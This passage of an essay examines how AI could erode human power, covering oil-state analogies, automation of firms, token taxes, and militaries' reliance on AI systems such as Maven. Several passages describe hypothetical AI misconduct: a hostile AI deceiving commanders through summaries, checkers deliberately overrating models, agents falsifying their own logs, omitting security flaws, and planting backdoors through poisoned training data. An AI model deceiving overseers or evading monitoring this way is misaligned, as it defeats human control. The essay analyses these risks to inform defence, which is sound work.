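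Norway is the usual counterexample. Its parliament had controlled the government for 85 years when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund, aims to spend only the expected return, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Withdrawals from the fund have recently covered between a fifth and a quarter of the budget. Norway's experience suggests that a well-established democracy can survive a windfall. But most Norwegian adults work, and the state has always needed them, so Norway can't show what happens when people have no economic role.

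Alaska is a closer test in one respect, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised larger payments, but legislators have mostly paid less than the old formula would give. Alaskans kept the vote, but it did not secure their dividend income. The US Constitution also protected them, and a country has no such outside guarantor.

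"Neglect" only partly describes how rentier states treat their citizens. Qatar and Kuwait give citizens generous services and public jobs but little say over who rules. Equatorial Guinea, where many people stayed poor through an oil boom, fits Drago and Laine's comparison better. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and have fewer rights than citizens. Being needed evidently gives workers little protection if an employer can easily replace them.

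Oil states still need some people's labor. In late 1978, strikes cut Iran's oil output from nearly six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the shah. His government could do without most Iranians' taxes but not without its oil workers. A state funded by fully automated data centers would have no equivalent workforce that could strike, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

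### Companies that stop hiring

Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to cut staff from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and does one employee's work for $10,000 a year. A cautious company starts by hiring fewer graduates, which saves money without layoffs. As the systems improve, it dismisses junior staff, perhaps during a recession, and then managers. Eventually only the top executives remain, and a few boards may replace them too, though Drago and Laine consider this last stage the most speculative.

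They think regulation, unions and skeptical executives could slow automation. They expect physical work to take longer to automate because useful robots will arrive later.

ECGI's *AI in the boardroom* argues that AI could also weaken a board's supervision of its chief executive while people still run the company. A chief executive who can't assess a deal may ask her board for help, but asking suggests that she isn't very good at her job. She can ask an AI adviser instead. The board then hears less about the business and finds it harder to monitor or replace her.

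### Taxing AI use

Taxes on wages can't support a government if wages shrink far enough. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people respond to higher taxes by working less or reporting less income. With ε = 0.5, the most that labor taxes can raise falls from 46% of GDP when labor earns 60% of income to 18% when it earns 20%. Federal, state and local taxes in the United States total about 25% of GDP. Labor taxes alone could not raise that much if labor's share of income fell below about 29%.

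Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies usually bill by. At a 10% rate, the government would collect 10 cents on every $1 of tokens a customer bought. The cloud company running the model would check how many tokens the developer had sold. If it couldn't verify the count, it would apply a typical figure for that kind of model, and if that failed, auditors would examine the model's internal workings. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without data centers would get a share.

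The token tax would apply only to final consumers. Exempting business purchases avoids taxing the same product twice, but an employer that replaced its accountants with AI would apparently pay no tax on the tokens it used. US federal income and payroll taxes on individuals raise more than $4 trillion a year. To match that, a 10% token tax would need over $40 trillion of taxable sales, which is more than the country's GDP.

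Even a successful token tax would, like oil, give the government an income that didn't depend on its citizens' work. Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to help citizens. Their timing seems right, and Norway's experience also suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives. But even if the tax passed early, it would still be up to later governments to share the proceeds.

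### Votes, loyal AI and time to react

One objection is that people don't have to be productive to vote. Most pensioners don't work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may keep the vote but have less influence through it. Pensioners are also only part of an electorate, and workers who expect to grow old themselves support them. Nobody has tested whether an electorate entirely of dependents would do as well.

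Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report on coups, raises other objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Like Trammell and Patel, he expects the profits from AI's work to go to its human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at over 50%. He suggests the state could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so nobody would need a new payment each year. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI that truly served people could leave people better off, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

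Kulveit replied in the comments that rights to property and benefits both depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Another commenter answered for Kulveit that someone who loses his savings can live on wages if he still has a job, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Kulveit asked whom a government's AI systems would be loyal to. If they served the state as an institution, officials might merely approve whatever the systems proposed, and if they served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. A constitution could also divide authority over AI among ministers, legislators and judges, as it now does with authority over officials. Kulveit's two cases don't answer Davidson's question of why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

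Kulveit also doubts that formal power lasts. The British government does many things in the king's name that the king has no say in. A reader objected that English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a violent AI takeover. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as an example of painless decline. Later monarchs peacefully gave up much of their remaining power, but they knew that Charles I had been executed.

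Giving every person a loyal AI might not be enough either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition would still produce a race to the bottom. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that states and corporations pursue goals of their own. In its example, people have 60% of the world's ability to act, and corporations and states have 20% each. If personal AI doubled what individuals could do, while AI made corporations and states ten times as effective, each individual could do more than before, but individuals' share of the total would fall to 120 out of 520, or 23%.

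Gradual change should at least give people time to react. Davidson would leave most of the work on this problem until later, when people understand it better and have more capable AI to help. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist to lose out to those who don't, as when a cautious company loses customers. Davidson's argument also doesn't account for the leverage people would lose while the evidence accumulated.

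Davidson accepts that most people could lose power to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose theirs too, as long as their AI told them the truth. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if he is right, eight billion people could no longer do much to hold a hostile AI population in check, because it would have to deceive or defeat only the few who still gave the orders.

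### Using AI and depending on it

According to the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half would be using it by early 2031. Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

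Like the earlier figures for doctors and government employees, these figures count users and don't show how many could manage without AI. The flat profit figure suggests that many companies could still give up AI without losing much money, although a firm can depend on a tool that doesn't raise its profits, as most do on email. The Fable 5 outage didn't test whether companies could manage without AI, because customers still had other models.

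Dependence can also grow after adoption has stopped. If a company hires no junior staff and loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year, half of the people who know how to do the work themselves will have left after

ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

After 15 years, only about a fifth will remain. The first signs of such a hiring gap may already be visible. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If a company stopped training replacements, the Census survey would still count it as one AI user, as it did when its staff could have done the work themselves.

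## Intelligence and command systems that run on AI

Armed forces can lose skills just as companies can, and people may need those skills more urgently. When a state uses force, sensors and spies collect information, analysts interpret it, a commander decides, a network transmits the order, and soldiers or machines act. An AI population that controlled one of the early steps could misdirect an army of loyal human soldiers by giving it a false account of events.

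### Where AI sits in the chain

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed from a Pentagon project started in 2017. It combines data from sensors and intelligence reports on one screen, where users can identify targets, compare options and track results (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Officials say Maven helped find and bomb over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that it processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

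Maven also carries information up the chain of command. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports, which tell headquarters what each unit is doing, with a Maven application. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, an AI tool summarizes the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). Another tool summarizes diplomatic cables about which countries will let American aircraft land or fly over. These claims come from a single official.

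For office work, the Pentagon has GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September, more than two million people were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Officials say they use it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), so AI now helps write what legislators read about the armed forces. But much of this use is shallow. One official complained that GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to an email inbox.

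Less is public about China. In 2025 Reuters examined Chinese patents, research papers and procurement notices and found that the military wanted to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for planning and target recognition. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. These documents are good evidence of what China's military wants but weaker evidence that its units use such systems. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so the alliance and the United States now rely on the same supplier.

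### Advice and authority to act

Most of these systems give advice, and a person still has to order an attack. Some suppliers require this. OpenAI's published principles bar the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

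A person who has authority may not have time to use it well. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is one every 2.9 minutes. If 20 teams shared the work, each would have nearly an hour per target, and planners may have studied many of the targets before the war. But Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that in Gaza they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli military replied that its analysts check each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they could have refused any target but had almost no basis for doing so.

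A hostile AI population could do a lot through advice alone, even if commanders still gave all the orders. It could leave a report out of a summary, make a threat look minor, or steer investigators to the wrong data center. The players in RAND's exercises who couldn't tell whether they faced a Chinese attack or a rogue AI would have needed systems like Maven to find out.

The effect of an AI's bad advice is limited while people still decide whether to act on it, because they have to find it plausible given what else they know. An AI that wanted to hide a server room would only need officials to overlook it, but one that wanted them to bomb an ally would have to overcome everything they already believed about that ally. Bad advice is therefore more useful for concealment than for starting a war, except perhaps between countries that already expect to fight.

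### How separate systems fail together

An army might have hundreds of AI tools that look separate but run on the same base model. If they all fail at once because of something they share, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Two headquarters that use the same model to interpret satellite images could make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. A bad update could also reach every tool on the same day, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, or the supplier could stop providing the service.

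An enemy could tamper with the model before anyone installed it. In an experiment published in October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in language models by adding 250 documents to their training data. The number needed hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion. The experiment shows that planting a trigger can be easy, but not how much damage one could do, because this trigger only made the models produce gibberish and the models were far smaller than current military ones.

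Using one AI to check another may not help much. If one model writes a summary and a second approves it, a mistake that both tend to make will get through.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, with usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

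The study shows that buying AI models from different companies gives less variety than a buyer might expect. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about seven percentage points in one set and two in the other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The study doesn't prove that AI models are more alike than human analysts. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human experts would presumably also agree more often than chance.

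More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with a different measure. Later that year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models from many companies gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most compared it to a river or a weaver. The models in these studies are older than those the military now uses, but if the pattern has continued, newer models may be even more alike.

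Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of those rejected were probably poor candidates, so shared error explains only part of the gap. But 20 intelligence agencies screening reports in this way could all discard the same warning.

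The results for AI checkers are similar. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. This happened without any intent to deceive, but a hostile checker could deliberately overrate other models, including those that don't share its mistakes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

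The US military has recently had to replace a model it relied on. Anthropic's Claude had been in use for classified work since 2024 and was reportedly part of the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude, and the war with Iran began on February 28.

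The department missed the deadline. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said it had moved about 90% of the classified work to other models and had finished switching Maven over months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude had been built into Maven. On October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's order, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

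Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Reluctance may have caused some of the delay, since people who used Claude to sort intelligence considered it critical and a war was under way.

Anthropic had not cut off the service, so the military could keep using the old model while it installed new ones. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model disappeared overnight. It is more informative about what might happen if officials suspected that a model was hostile and had to choose between relying on it for several more months and fighting without it.

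Courts have disagreed about whether the supplier itself was a danger. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to make it refuse military tasks (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

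On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

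Both problems remain after the change of suppliers. The replacement models are also opaque, and OpenAI's contracts exclude using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Those terms are similar to the ones that started the dispute.

### The common-cause calculation

Engineers developed a simple formula for shared failures while studying nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Suppose that *n* systems do the same job and each has a probability *p* of failing when needed. A fraction β of those failures comes from a shared cause that disables every system. The probability that all of them fail is then roughly

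*P* ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every system fails for its own reasons. With three systems that each fail 1% of the time, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

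Even a small share of failures with a common cause removes most of the benefit of having spares. At β = 10%, adding ten more systems would leave the chance of total failure at about one in a thousand, while halving β would cut it to one in two thousand. An army that can afford either more systems or better separation between them should usually choose separation.

The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study counts only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not a value of β. It does affect how likely an officer is to notice the failure, because comparing two models' answers gives a warning only if they differ. By the study's average, they would differ in 40% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 67% if the models chose wrong answers at random.

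The formula also assumes that failures are accidents. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems mostly behave well until they attack, so estimates of *p* and β from past faults would not measure the risk of an attack. Three copies of one hostile model would probably all fail together. With three different models, the result would depend on whether they cooperated, which Karnofsky and Lee disagree about.

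### Suppliers, staff and drills

The Pentagon has responded to its dependence on Claude by buying AI models from several companies. Its GenAI.mil platform now offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to avoid being tied to one vendor, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Having several suppliers is useful if one goes bankrupt, withdraws its product or falls behind, but it helps less if their models make the same mistakes. Adding a supplier also takes time, since security approval for new software at the Pentagon can take up to 18 months.

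Meanwhile, the number of platforms is shrinking. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The military plans to merge more of its command tools into a single picture of the battlefield, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. This makes units less likely to work from contradictory information, which may save lives in a fast war. But if three companies' models all receive their data through Palantir's software, an intruder in that software could feed false data to all three.

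People could easily do some of the work by hand. For example, Transportation Command's daily summary would again take four or five hours of staff time. But at two minutes a page, one person can read only 240 pages in an eight-hour shift, so reading six million pages a day would take 25,000 people. Officers without AI would have to decide which pages to ignore, which takes practice.

Drills without AI would provide the practice. The US Naval Academy set a precedent in 2015 when it brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. But such drills take up training time and make a unit look slower than others. Current habits also favor using AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

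Separate channels of information help people notice a false report before they act on it. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes. The check worked because this data reached them by another route and they knew how to read it. Keeping such a route open today means paying for a second network and for specialists who may not be needed for years.

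For military decision support, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, audit logs, and tests of how people behave when working with the system. The logs would need protection from the AI systems they record, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified their own logs.

### Human control of nuclear launch

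In their 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use such weapons. The statement requires little change from either side, because people already make that decision. It does not provide for inspections, and Russia did not take part.

The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. A US president warned of a missile attack might have ten minutes or less to respond, with no time to investigate how the warning was produced. If AI had interpreted the radar data and written the briefing, the president would still fully control the launch but would depend entirely on the AI for the reason to order one. In a 2022 policy document, the United States went further and promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.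 That promise would be a better basis for an agreement with China, though neither side could easily check how the other's warning center used software.

Keeping AI out of nuclear warning altogether would lead to more mistakes if AI is better at telling a real attack from a false alarm. Letting AI advise against launching, but never raise an alarm, would prevent some of those mistakes. But a hostile AI could then advise officers not to respond to a real attack, so they would still need to see the raw data.

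### AI on the defenders' side

AI also helps people protect these systems. Some organizations in a trial of Anthropic's security models from April to July 2026 reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used a model to review eight working systems in 12 days, work the firm said would previously have taken a larger team months. A newer version is now available to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector.

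The trial's figures come from the participants, and Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. People still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, and Anthropic expects this to become the bottleneck. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where experts, like Buterin, thought AI might eventually help defenders of software more than attackers. They expected attackers to turn to deceiving people instead, and thought paperwork, cost and too many alerts would slow defenders' use of AI.

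Repairing flaws makes it harder for a rogue AI to break in from outside, because it can't use the ones that have been fixed. Repairs give less protection against a model that is already inside as a trusted tool. A hostile model could leave the most useful flaws out of its reports, much as Kokotajlo feared that AI would leave out the defenses that worked. A security team could catch this by running a rival company's model on the same code, unless the second model misses the same flaws.
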